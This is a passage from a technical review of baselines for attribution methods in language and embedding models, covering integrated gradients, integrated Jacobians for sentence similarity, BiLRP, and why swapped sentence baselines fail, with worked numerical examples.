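Steerling-8B avoids the problem by learning a mask token throughout its training. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns by restoring damaged texts. Training picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with the mask token with probability t, and asks the model for the originals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p\big(x^i \mid x_t\big)\right]$$

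Here x_t is the damaged text and M is the set of masked positions. BERT trains on a similar task, but with only a minority of the tokens masked. A diffusion model also trains on texts with most of their words masked, which it needs because it generates text by starting from masks and filling them in.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states that any attribution based on removing words is valid only if the model was trained on texts with words removed in the same way. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so the paper uses the mask embedding as its baseline.

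Even Steerling-8B may have had little training on long prompts made only of masks. Its training divides a text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate for each one. The chance that a block gets a rate above 0.9 is at most one in ten, so the chance that ten blocks all do is at most one in ten billion. The training includes many heavily masked blocks, but almost always alongside blocks with many real words. Masking one word or one block at a time would stay much closer to the training.

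That would also better fit the paper's definition of a token's attribution, which is the change in the output when the mask replaces that token and the others stay. Integrated gradients from a fully masked text can give a different number, as the "not good" example showed. The paper also requires attributions to predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone removes a word. This would be a good test, but none of the paper's four interpretability measures applies it to input tokens, because they all concern the model's internal concepts. The argument for the mask baseline is strong, but the evidence for it here is one illustrated example.

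The main drawback is that someone has to train a new model. According to the paper, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That makes it a serious option for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the output of an existing decoder.

### Teaching an existing model about missing words

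An existing decoder can learn to treat a filler as missing text if its developers train it further on texts with some words replaced by that filler. The filler can be a new mask token or any fixed vector, as long as training and attribution use the same one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites earlier work by Madsen and colleagues that used masking in fine-tuning for this purpose, and predicts that this gives weaker guarantees than masking throughout pretraining.

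Wang and colleagues show that decoders can tolerate this kind of training, though they used it to prevent memorisation. They removed at most a tenth of the tokens in the half that the model found easiest to predict. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's average mathematics score from 44.5 to 45.5 without reducing its general abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics score rose from 50.6 to 51.8 and the general score fell from 75.6 to 75.5.

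A model trained this way would still not be ready for a baseline that replaces every word, because on average at most one token in twenty was missing during training, and the missing tokens were the predictable ones. For attribution, the model must also handle gaps at surprising and important words, and many gaps at once if the baseline replaces the whole text. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, heavier removal lowered the mathematics score, which was 44.3 without removal, 44.9 with a maximum rate of 10 per cent, 43.8 with 20 per cent and 42.7 with 40 per cent. Perhaps mixing a few heavily damaged texts with many intact ones would avoid this drop, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

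Further training also changes the model, so the attributions explain the new version, which may rely on different input words from the original. Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a particular answer can't substitute a retrained copy without first showing that the two behave alike, and even identical answers wouldn't prove that they rely on the same input words. People without access to the weights can't use this remedy.

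### Doing without a baseline

The remaining option is to measure how sensitive the output is at the real input, without a second input to compare it with. *Jacobian Scopes* proposes three such methods. All of them start from y, the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and from J_t, the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. They then pick a direction v in the space of y and compute

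$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

The length of vᵀJ_t is the largest change in y along v, per unit length of the nudge, that a tiny nudge to the token embedding can cause. If vᵀJ_t = (3, 4), its length is 5, so a nudge of length 0.01 can move y along v by at most 0.05.

The three methods differ in the choice of v. Semantic Scope uses the output vector of one target word, so the influence is the length of the plain gradient of that word's score. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y would most alter the predicted probabilities of all words. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y. A longer y makes the prediction more confident, so this method finds the tokens that control how confident the prediction is.

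Each of the three new methods needs only one backward pass through the network, about a twentieth of the computation of integrated gradients with 20 steps. In the ablation test with zeros, the best of the three significantly beat the better of integrated gradients and input times gradient in 10 of 12 combinations. The margins were often small, such as −1.17 for Fisher Scope against −1.12 for input times gradient on LLaMA-3.2 3B and LAMBADA. The comparison also slightly favours the new methods, because it pits the best of three against the best of two and chooses both on the same passages used for the significance test. The test also still needs a filler, because it replaces the top tokens with zeros or padding.

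Dropping the baseline means giving up completeness, so a user can't say that a word accounts for a third of the score. The influences are also lengths, so they have no sign, and "fun" and "confusing" could both rank high in a film review. Finally, a token gets no influence where the output has flattened out, which is the problem that led to integrated gradients.

RMS normalisation also distorts gradients. If a token's embedding were half as long but pointed the same way, the first block would receive almost the same vector, but the gradient would be twice as large. Scoring tokens by the length of the plain gradient therefore tends to favour those with short embeddings. Input times gradient largely corrects this by multiplying by the embedding, but it brings back the comparison with a zero baseline.

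*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects more broadly that gradients describe tiny changes, whereas people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Gradients can predict that only if the model is roughly linear over the larger change. *Jacobian Scopes* replies that its methods do well when tested by removing whole tokens, which supports using them to rank tokens but not to predict how much the output will change. Measuring the size of the effect requires removing the word and running the model again, for instance by hiding the word with the attention mask. Replacing the word with a natural alternative also works, but the result then depends on which alternative was chosen and doesn't measure the effect of simply removing the word.

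## What must a baseline satisfy when a model compares two sentences?

Write s(a) and s(b) for the sentence embeddings of texts a and b, and s_k for entry k. If a sentence encoder compares them with a dot product, the similarity score is

$$f(a,b) = s(a)\cdot s(b) = \sum_k s_k(a)\,s_k(b)$$

Every term in the score f(a, b) multiplies something from text a by something from text b. We can still explain the score with ordinary integrated gradients if we hold b fixed and treat f as a function of a alone. Each word of a then gets a number, but we can't tell from that number which words of b the word matched.

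Suppose a model adds up token embeddings to get the sentence embedding, with (1, 0) for "cat" and "kitten" and (0, 1) for "sleeps" and "dozes". The texts "cat sleeps" and "kitten dozes" have a similarity of 2, and with a zero baseline each word contributes 1. If the model had swapped the embeddings of "kitten" and "dozes", it would be matching "cat" with "dozes", but the similarity would still be 2 and each word would still contribute 1. Only scores for pairs of words across the two texts reveal the mistake. In a real example from Möller and colleagues, pair scores show a model relating "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other.

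### From four scores to a matrix

Integrated Jacobians, the extension of integrated gradients that produces these pair scores, uses a baseline for each text, r_a and r_b. The derivation starts from four similarity scores:

$$f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

We can group them as

$$\big[f(a,b) - f(r_a,b)\big] - \big[f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,r_b)\big]$$

The left bracket is the gain in similarity to b when a replaces its baseline. The right bracket is the gain in similarity to b's baseline, r_b, from the same replacement. Subtracting the right bracket from the left leaves the part of the gain that depends on having b rather than r_b.

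Möller and colleagues write this expression as a double integral over a second derivative, which works for any differentiable model with two inputs. For a dot product there is a shorter route, because the four scores factorise:

$$\big[s(a) - s(r_a)\big]\cdot\big[s(b) - s(r_b)\big]$$

Each bracket is now a difference between two outputs of the encoder, which integrated gradients can divide among the input entries. For entry k of the first bracket,

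$$s_k(a) - s_k(r_a) = \sum_i J^a_{ki}\,(a_i - r_{a,i}), \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. J^a is the average of the encoder's Jacobians along the path, hence the name. Doing the same for b and multiplying the two results gives a score for every pair of entries:

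$$A_{ij} = (a_i - r_{a,i})\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b_j - r_{b,j})$$

This works only because the encoder processes each text separately. If a model reads both texts together, the derivatives for one text depend on the other, and the expression no longer splits into two parts.

A text of ten tokens with 768 numbers each has 7,680 entries, so there are about 59 million ways to pair an entry from one such text with an entry from another. Summing the values for all pairs that belong to the same two tokens reduces these to a 10 × 10 matrix.

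### The baseline terms

The entries of the matrix add up to the four scores we started from:

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij} = f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

The attributions should add up to f(a,b), the model's score for sentences a and b, so the three other scores, which involve a baseline, have to be zero. They could also cancel for a particular pair, but the method needs a baseline that works for all pairs. A baseline r works if its sentence embedding s(r) is the zero vector, since the dot product of that vector with any other is zero. If both sentences use the same baseline, only a zero embedding makes all three scores zero, because f(r,r) is the squared length of s(r). Ordinary sentences, including the other sentence of the pair, don't meet this requirement.

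An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. The model again adds up token embeddings, which are (0, 2) for "hot", (2, 0) for "coffee", (0, −1) for "cold" and (1, 0) for "tea". "Hot coffee" becomes (2, 2) and "cold tea" becomes (1, −1), so their similarity is 0. Padding has the same embedding as "tea".

| Pair | Zero baseline | Padding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| hot, cold | −2 | −1 |
| hot, tea | 0 | 0 |
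| coffee, cold | 0 | −1 |
| coffee, tea | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | −2 |

With zeros as the baseline, the matrix explains the score: the drinks match, the temperatures clash, and the two effects cancel. With padding, the baseline terms are 4, 2 and 4, so the sum is 0 − 4 − 2 + 4 = −2. The match between the drinks also disappears, because "tea" is the same as its baseline.

### The embedding shift

Möller and colleagues write that "it is not trivial to find such an input" for a real encoder, meaning an input that the encoder maps to the zero vector. All 768 entries of the sentence embedding would have to be zero. A computer search over token embeddings might find a solution, since ten tokens offer 7,680 numbers to adjust. But the result could easily contain strong signals that happen to cancel, and such an input would not be empty. If the encoder scales its output to length 1, as many do, no input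 can map to the zero vector.

Möller and colleagues change the encoder instead. They take a padding sequence as long as the text, encode it, and subtract the result from the text's sentence embedding. If s′ is the original encoder and r_c the padding sequence for a text c, the new encoder is

$$s(c) = s'(c) - s'(r_c)$$

The padding sequence now has a sentence embedding of exactly zero. They call the choice of padding arbitrary, and any other input would also satisfy the equation.

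Subtracting a fixed vector from the sentence embeddings changes neither the derivatives nor the difference between text and baseline, so every A_ij stays the same. The shift instead changes the model's score to match the sum of the attributions. In the example, the shifted sentence embeddings are (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and their similarity is −2, which is what the padding matrix already summed to.

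The model therefore needs further training. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because the cosine is undefined for a zero vector. The ordinary models used the same fine-tuning data, but with cosine similarity and no shift. The table gives the Spearman correlation (times 100) between model scores and human ratings, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

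| Model | Ordinary, cosine | Shifted, cosine | Shifted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

The top two models had learned to compare sentences before this experiment. The better one, S-MPNet, loses only 1.7 points, which Möller and colleagues call a modest loss. However, that figure uses the cosine of the shifted embeddings, while the matrix sums to their dot product. The dot product is the score that the attributions explain, and it reaches only 82.6, five points below the ordinary model.

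The exact sum also requires enough steps along the path. For S-MPNet, attributions to the ninth of its twelve layers were off by about 0.005 with 50 steps. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for a similar error, and earlier layers hadn't begun to converge after 2,500. Möller and colleagues therefore usually explain the score in terms of a middle layer. The path then runs from that layer's vectors for padding to its vectors for the text. At that layer, each position's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so an entry labelled "coffee" and "tea" partly reflects the words around them.

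### Cosine similarity at the zero vector

A sentence's cosine similarity to itself is always 1, but its dot product with itself can be any positive number. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) return to cosine similarity in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*. They argue that the sum used to approximate the integral starts one step away from the baseline, so the computation never normalises the zero vector.

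Whether this is safe depends on where the program divides by the lengths. It can compute the matrix for the dot product first and then divide every entry by the lengths of the two real sentence embeddings:

$$A^{\cos}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\lVert s(a)\rVert\,\lVert s(b)\rVert}$$

The entries of A sum to the dot product of the shifted embeddings, so the new entries sum exactly to their cosine. The calculation doesn't use the baseline's length. However, this version treats the lengths of the two shifted embeddings as fixed, even though they also depend on the words.

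The alternative is to normalise the sentence embedding at every step and integrate the derivatives of the normalised vector. The normalised embedding already has length 1 a tiny step away from zero, and the integral misses that jump, so avoiding the zero vector itself doesn't help.

For example, a model might embed a sentence by adding up its token embeddings, with zero as the baseline. If text a has the token embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 4), and text b has (4, 0) and (0, 3), the sentence embeddings are (3, 4) and (4, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.96. On the path from the baseline to a, the sentence embedding is α(3, 4). This normalises to (0.6, 0.8) for every α above 0, so the normalised embedding doesn't change after the initial jump away from the baseline.

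| Pair of tokens | Dividing by final lengths | Normalising at each of 50 steps | Normalising at each of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| first of a, first of b | 0.48 | 4.48 | 10.21 |
| first of a, second of b | 0 | −4.48 | −10.21 |
| second of a, first of b | 0 | −4.48 | −10.21 |
| second of a, second of b | 0.48 | 4.48 | 10.21 |
| Sum | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Normalising along the path gives the wrong total, and adding steps makes the individual scores worse. For a linear encoder, the scores with N steps grow with the square of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which has no upper limit. Real encoders are not linear, but smooth ones are almost linear close to the baseline, so their scores should grow in the same way once the steps get close enough to it.

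The argument about never reaching the zero vector is needed only for normalising along the path, yet the results look more like division by the final lengths. Möller and colleagues report that the positive entries for their shifted model only sometimes sum to more than 1, whereas from the calculation above we would expect large positive and negative entries that cancel. This evidence is indirect, but users of their program, xsbert, can test this interpretation by checking whether the matrix for a shifted model sums to the cosine.

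Training with the cosine nearly eliminates the loss in performance. The shifted model reached a correlation of 87.5, compared with 87.8 for an unshifted model with the same training, and the difference was not statistically significant. The version trained with the dot product reached 86.0. All three models beat the downloaded model, which scored 83.4, because they had trained on the benchmark's training data. Because of this retraining, the exact attributions describe the new model, not the one people download.

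### Approximate attributions for unmodified models

To explain a model without retraining it, the 2024 paper drops the shift and lives with the baseline terms. It assumes that a padding sequence has a similarity of about 0 to any real sentence and about 1 to another padding sequence. Then

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij} \approx f(a,b) - 0 - 0 + 1 = f(a,b) + 1$$

Normalising along the path causes no trouble at the baseline here, because the embedding of padding isn't zero.

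One of the paper's examples compares two sentences about a dog chasing a cat. The unshifted model gives them a similarity of 0.703. The sentences' similarities to padding are 0.030 and 0.051, and the two padding sequences, which differ in length, have a similarity of 0.987. The matrix should therefore sum to 0.703 − 0.030 − 0.051 + 0.987 = 1.609, so more than half of the total distributed among the words comes from the three terms that involve padding.

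Suppose two unrelated sentences have embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and padding has embedding (0, 0, 1). The sentence embeddings are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. But their differences from padding are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a dot product of 1. The extra 1 comes from the −1 in both differences, which reflects only that neither sentence is padding, but the matrix attributes it to the sentences' words.

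Möller and colleagues measured the baseline terms on the test sentences of the STS benchmark. Of the similarities between a sentence and padding, 85.8 per cent were within 0.1 of zero. The similarity between the two padding sequences fell below 0.9 in only 6.7 per cent of cases. The assumptions usually hold, but the first fails for roughly one sentence in seven. Computing these terms for a given sentence pair gives the exact error in the total but doesn't show how that error is spread over the word pairs.

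To find out how much the spread matters, they compared the approximate matrices of the unshifted model with the exact matrices of the shifted one. For the eleventh layer, the rank correlation between the two was 0.81 on pairs with a similarity above 0.75. On pairs above 0.5, it was 0.60 for the tenth layer and 0.40 for the ninth. The two methods agreed more closely on the strongest entries. By the paper's overlap scores, they shared about nine of their top ten entries at the eleventh layer and seven or eight at the eighth.

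Approximate and exact attributions did not agree for very dissimilar sentences, probably because of the extra 1. If two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, the extra 1 makes up 56 per cent of the total of 1.8. If their similarity is 0.1, it makes up 91 per cent of 1.1, and the matrix almost entirely reflects how both texts differ from padding.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models rather than from the approximation. The two matrices come from separate models, and the shift can lead these to learn different things even though the training was the same. Comparing two shifted models trained with different random seeds would show how much disagreement to expect even between models of the same kind.

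Averages over many texts seem more reliable than single matrices. Möller and colleagues ranked words in Quora questions by their average score when they occurred in both texts, and the rankings from the shifted and downloaded models had a correlation of 0.81. But the models differed on grammatical roles. Pairs of a subject and a main verb often had the top scores in the downloaded model but came only fourteenth in the shifted one. Claims about which kinds of words a model matches can therefore depend on the version used.

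### Images and captions

CLIP models compare pictures with captions, using an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching pairs similar embeddings. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated Jacobians to these models, with a black image as the baseline for the picture and padding as the baseline for the caption. This gives a score for each pair of a token and an image patch.

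They assume that all three baseline terms are close to zero, including the similarity between the black image and padding. The matrix would then sum to about f(a,b), without the extra 1. This assumption is more plausible for an image and a text than for two texts, because the baselines are different inputs to different encoders. But they also use CLIP's text encoder to compare two captions. Both baselines are then the same padding sequence, whose cosine similarity to itself is 1, so the assumption can't hold.

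Moeller and colleagues test how well their method ranks the pairs, and the ranking can be good even if the total is off. In pictures from the COCO dataset, they selected an object's name in the caption and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box that people had drawn around the object. It did in 79.0 per cent of cases for OpenAI's original CLIP, compared with 54.6 per cent for InteractionCAM, the best comparison method. They show that integrated Jacobians reduce to InteractionCAM when the baselines are zero and the path has a single step. Either the better baselines or the longer path could therefore explain the gain, and running integrated Jacobians with zero baselines and many steps would separate the two.

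When a picture contained two objects, the pair score between one object's name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6 per cent of cases, as one would hope. The score between a name and the object's own box was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses the method to model eye movements. In a 1999 experiment, people viewing a scene turned to the cake before it was mentioned if they heard "the boy will eat", but didn't single it out if they heard "the boy will move". Shankar and colleagues added up the attributions of the words heard so far, set negative values to zero, and compared the target object's share with that of the other objects. In all four CLIP models they analysed, verbs like "eat" raised the target's share before it was named, and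 the advantage mostly disappeared once it was named.

A footnote justifies the baseline by citing the 2024 work, which it says found very good agreement between approximate and exact attributions, so the baseline terms can be ignored in practice. This overstates the evidence, because the agreement was good near the output and for similar sentences but weak elsewhere. The 2024 paper also describes the similarity between the two padding sequences as never negligible, and it tested sentence encoders, not CLIP.

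The main result is probably less vulnerable to baseline error than the footnote. It compares two captions for the same picture that differ only in the verb, so much of any baseline error should affect both and cancel. Some may remain, because setting negative values to zero and rescaling affects the two captions differently. The study also excluded a fifth model, which gave the target object negative attributions as soon as the verb began. Shankar and colleagues suspect a fault in the model or in their processing. The three baseline terms would be easy to check first.

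### Toolkits and newer embedding models

Software now makes the approximate method easy to apply. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) presents XPLAINSIM, a toolkit for explaining unmodified encoders, including the multilingual models E5 and GTE. The documentation for another package, retrivex, repeats the assumption that padding has close to zero similarity with most inputs.

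Opitz and colleagues describe the matrix as summing to approximately the similarity score. According to the 2024 formula, an unmodified encoder should give a sum about 1 higher, so the description needs a correction for the baseline terms. One of their results fits the larger total. In a search model, the attribution of a single word in a passage reached 1.70, although a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. (Negative scores elsewhere in the matrix could also make room for such a value.)

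Their main test is less sensitive to this because it only requires the right word pairs to stand out from the others. They turned the matrices into word alignments between English and ten other languages and compared these with alignments made by people. E5 and GTE both scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and completeness, compared with 0.25 for pairing words by position.

The figure of 85.8 per cent comes from a single base model, all-mpnet-base-v2. The assumption about padding is more doubtful for some recent models, which give high cosine similarities even to unrelated texts. If the embeddings of real sentences all point in roughly the same direction, the embedding of padding might too. Two sentences could have a similarity of 0.8, for instance, while the two padding sequences have a similarity of 1.

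| Similarity of padding to each sentence | Sum of the matrix |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 |

At 0.5, the sum equals the score only because 0.5 + 0.5 happens to cancel the 1. A correct total therefore doesn't prove that the baseline terms are zero, so users need to check each term separately.

The matrix can still be useful when texts have a high similarity to padding. Subtracting the padding embedding would then remove much of the direction that all texts share, and the matrix would show what two sentences have in common beyond that. This quantity differs from the model's similarity score, but it may be more interesting for a model that scores unrelated texts at 0.7.

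### BiLRP, which uses no baseline input

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, explain similarity scores with BiLRP, a method that doesn't need a second input. It rests on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output back through the network and divides it at every layer in proportion to what each neuron contributed. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a value that carries a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. BiLRP does this for every entry m of both sentence embeddings and multiplies the results:

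$$R_{ij} = \sum_m R^{(m)}_i(a)\,R^{(m)}_j(b)$$

Relevance propagation replaces the baseline with rules for passing relevance back through the network. A neuron that contributes zero receives no relevance, so the rules treat zero as "no information" at every layer. They also treat attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, although both depend on the words. A simpler method, Hessian × Product, multiplies the second derivatives of the score by the two inputs. When the score is a dot product, this is the same formula as integrated Jacobians with zero baselines and one step, so the method has an implicit baseline of zero, as input times gradient does.

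Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a BERT model they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share, so they knew which pairs of words should matter. The average cosine similarity between the attributions and the correct pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for Hessian × Product, and 0.67 for a plain comparison of token embeddings. Like the earlier test with planted words, this test needs no replacement token, so it would also work for comparing baselines for integrated Jacobians.

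BiLRP's scores don't add up exactly to the similarity, because the network's layers add constants that belong to no word. Integrated Jacobians don't have this problem, because they explain the difference between the text and the baseline, and both pass through the same constants. But they are much slower. For sentence embeddings with 768 entries, BiLRP needs 768 backward passes through the network for each text, which took about two minutes per pair on one graphics card. Integrated Jacobians need that many at every step of the path.

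## Why can't two sentences serve as baselines for each other?

A swapped baseline replaces padding with real text by using each of the two sentences being compared as the baseline for the other. The appeal is that both ends of every path are real sentences. The encoder needs no retraining, the cosine is defined at both ends, and nobody has to choose a filler.

The literature on baselines offers some support for this idea. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists a paraphrase of a sentence among the common kinds of baseline. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) requires the baseline to come from the data distribution. The model in that paper classifies particle collisions, where a row of zeros may not describe anything physical.

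The points along the path between two sentences are still not real text. But if the sentences differ in a single word, only that word changes along the path, so the input changes much less than when padding replaces the whole text. The swapped baseline fails instead because its matrix doesn't explain the similarity between the sentences.

No one seems to have published an experiment that uses two sentences as baselines for each other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes two ways of attributing similarity to pairs of tokens, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP. Neither uses the other sentence as a baseline. Shankar and colleagues (August 2026) still specify "uninformative reference inputs" for both the caption and the picture, though a swap would be impossible there because one can't subtract a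 caption from a picture. The results below are therefore derived from the published formula, not from experiments.

### What the four scores become

The entries of the integrated Jacobians matrix add up to four similarity scores, which for a dot product factorise:

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij} = f(a,b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b) + f(r_a,r_b) = \big[s(a)-s(r_a)\big]\cdot\big[s(b)-s(r_b)\big]$$

This holds for any pair of baselines, including real sentences. But Möller and colleagues need every score that involves a baseline to be zero, and when two sentences a and b serve as baselines for each other, some of these scores are for a sentence compared with itself. The table shows the result for sentence embeddings of length 1, where c is the similarity of a and b.

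| Baselines | f(a, r_b) | f(r_a, b) | f(r_a, r_b) | Sum of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the method requires | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| Padding, unmodified encoder | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about c + 1 |
| b for both texts | c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | 1 | 1 | c | 2c − 2 |

### One sentence as the baseline for both

Suppose b is the baseline for both texts. Every entry of the matrix contains the factor (b_j − r_{b,j}), the difference between b and its baseline. This difference is now zero, so the whole matrix is zero, whatever the encoder and however similar the sentences. Using a as the baseline for both texts also gives a zero matrix, because the difference between a and its baseline is the other factor in every entry.

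The four scores are consistent with this, since f(a,b) − f(a,b) − f(b,b) + f(b,b) = 0. Checking the matrix against the four scores would therefore show no error. Only a comparison with f(a,b) itself, which is how Möller and colleagues measure their error, would show that the matrix leaves out the whole similarity.

### Each sentence as the baseline for the other

With the swapped baseline, r_a = b and r_b = a. The path for a runs from b to a, and the path for b runs from a to b:

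$$x(\alpha) = b + \alpha(a-b), \qquad y(\beta) = a + \beta(b-a)$$

These are the same line in opposite directions, because y(β) = x(1 − β). The average Jacobian doesn't depend on the direction of travel, so both texts have the same integrated Jacobian, J. (With N steps, the usual sum includes the end of each path but not its start. The two computed Jacobians then differ by 1/N of the difference between the encoder's Jacobians at a and at b, which vanishes as N grows.) The matrix becomes

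$$A_{ij} = -(a_i - b_i)\Big(\sum_k J_{ki}J_{kj}\Big)(a_j - b_j)$$

and its entries add up to

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij} = -\lVert s(a)-s(b)\rVert^2 = 2f(a,b) - \lVert s(a)\rVert^2 - \lVert s(b)\rVert^2$$

For embeddings of length 1, this is 2c − 2, which is never positive. It is 0 for sentences with the same embedding and −2 for sentences with a similarity of 0. The total increases with similarity, but without normalisation, a pair with a higher similarity can have a lower total. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a dot product of 10 and a matrix sum of −81, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0 and a matrix sum of −2.

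The individual entries are no better. Let v_t be the part of the change from s(b) to s(a) that integrated gradients credits to position t. Summing the matrix over the numbers in each token embedding gives

$$A_{tu} = -\,v_t\cdot v_u$$

This entry compares the change at position t with the change at position u, and each change involves both sentences, but a user would read it as the match between word t of a and word u of b. If the sentences have the same token at position t, v_t is zero, and so are the token's whole row and column. If the tokens differ, the entry that pairs them is −‖v_t‖², which is never positive, even for perfect synonyms. The matrix is also symmetric, so word 1 of a and word 2 of b always get the same score as word 2 of a and word 1 of b.

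### "Cat sleeps" and "cat naps"

For example, suppose an encoder adds up token embeddings, which are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "sleeps" and (0.2, 0.9) for "naps". If a is "cat sleeps" and b is "cat naps", the sentence embeddings are (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9), and their dot product is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

For a linear encoder like this one, the dot product splits exactly into contributions from pairs of features, as Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) show in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, which introduced BiLRP. Integrated Jacobians with a zero baseline give the same split. Reversing the words of b, as in the last column of the table, leaves the sentence embedding and the similarity of 2.1 unchanged.

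| Pair (word of a, word of b) | Zero baseline | Swapped, b is "cat naps" | Swapped, b is "naps cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| cat, naps | 0.2 | 0 | −1.45 |
| sleeps, cat | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| sleeps, naps | 0.9 | −0.05 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 2.1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With a zero baseline, the shared word "cat" contributes most, followed by the near-synonyms. With the swapped baseline and "cat naps", the shared word contributes nothing. The only nonzero entry is the −0.05 for "sleeps" and "naps", which comes from the small difference between them: (−0.2, 0.1) · (0.2, −0.1) = −0.05. A reader of this matrix would conclude that nothing makes the sentences similar and that the two verbs make them slightly less so.

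Integrated gradients is "blind to the common information" in input and baseline, as Bardhan and colleagues put it, so a word such as "cat" that is in the same position in both sentences gets no attribution. Black pixels get none against a black baseline for the same reason, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this problem as inherent in any baseline that has to be a possible input.

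This effect can be useful. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the baseline is a perfect healthy counterpart of a patient's data, integrated gradients gives non-zero attributions only to the entries that the disease changed. That suits a doctor looking for the disease, but not someone asking why two sentences are similar, who wants to see what they share.

### Shared words in a real encoder

The words two sentences share can greatly affect the similarity score a real encoder gives them. Möller and colleagues give the example of "A puppy was born in X" and "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?", where X is the same place in both sentences. An unmodified encoder gave these a similarity above 0.3 when X was Auckland, Cambodia or Granville, but only 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA.

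The place name is at the same word position in both sentences, so the swapped baseline would always give it an attribution of zero. The total would still vary with the place, from −1.74 at a similarity of 0.13 to −1.40 at 0.3 (ignoring any padding needed to make the lengths equal). The matrix entries for "puppy", "hurricanes" and the other words would have to account for this variation, although only the place changed.

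The same paper compares pairs such as "This house is beautiful" and "This house is pretty" with pairs such as "This house is beautiful" and "This house is ugly". It uses 23 sets of adjectives, each with a synonym and an opposite. With the paper's own baselines, pairs of opposites generally got lower attributions than pairs of synonyms, but rarely negative ones. This shows that the model hardly treats opposite adjectives as evidence against similarity.

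With a swapped baseline, the four tokens shared by each pair ("this", "house", "is" and the full stop) would get zero attribution, as would the start and end markers. If each adjective is a single token, its attribution must therefore equal the total, 2c − 2. This value would be negative for synonyms as well as opposites, and one could compute it from the similarity score without any gradients.

A word shared by both sentences gets a score of exactly zero only when the attributions are to the token embeddings. Möller and colleagues usually explain a middle layer, where "cat" before "sleeps" has a slightly different vector from "cat" before "naps". A shared word can then get a small nonzero score, but this reflects how the surrounding words changed its vector, not its presence in both sentences.

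### Word order

Reversing b in the example changes the matrix but not the model or the similarity, because the encoder ignores word order. In the previous column, "cat" and "cat" scored 0. With b reversed, "cat" matches "cat", "sleeps" matches "naps", and the two mismatched pairs are negative, which could easily be mistaken for a successful explanation.

The difference arises because Integrated Jacobians subtract each token of the baseline from the token at the same position in the text. When both sentences begin with "cat", subtracting at the first position gives (0, 0). When b begins with "naps", it gives (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.9) = (0.8, −0.9), and subtracting at the second position gives (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The negative of their dot product is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which appears twice because the matrix is symmetric.

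Replacing "naps" with "the" shows that the plausible pattern is an accident. We give "the" the embedding (0, 0), so it can't contribute to any similarity. For "cat sleeps" and "the cat", a zero baseline gives 1 to the pair of "cat" tokens and 0 to every other pair. The swapped baseline also gives 1 to the "cat" pair, but it must give 1 to "sleeps" and "the" as well, even though "the" has no content.

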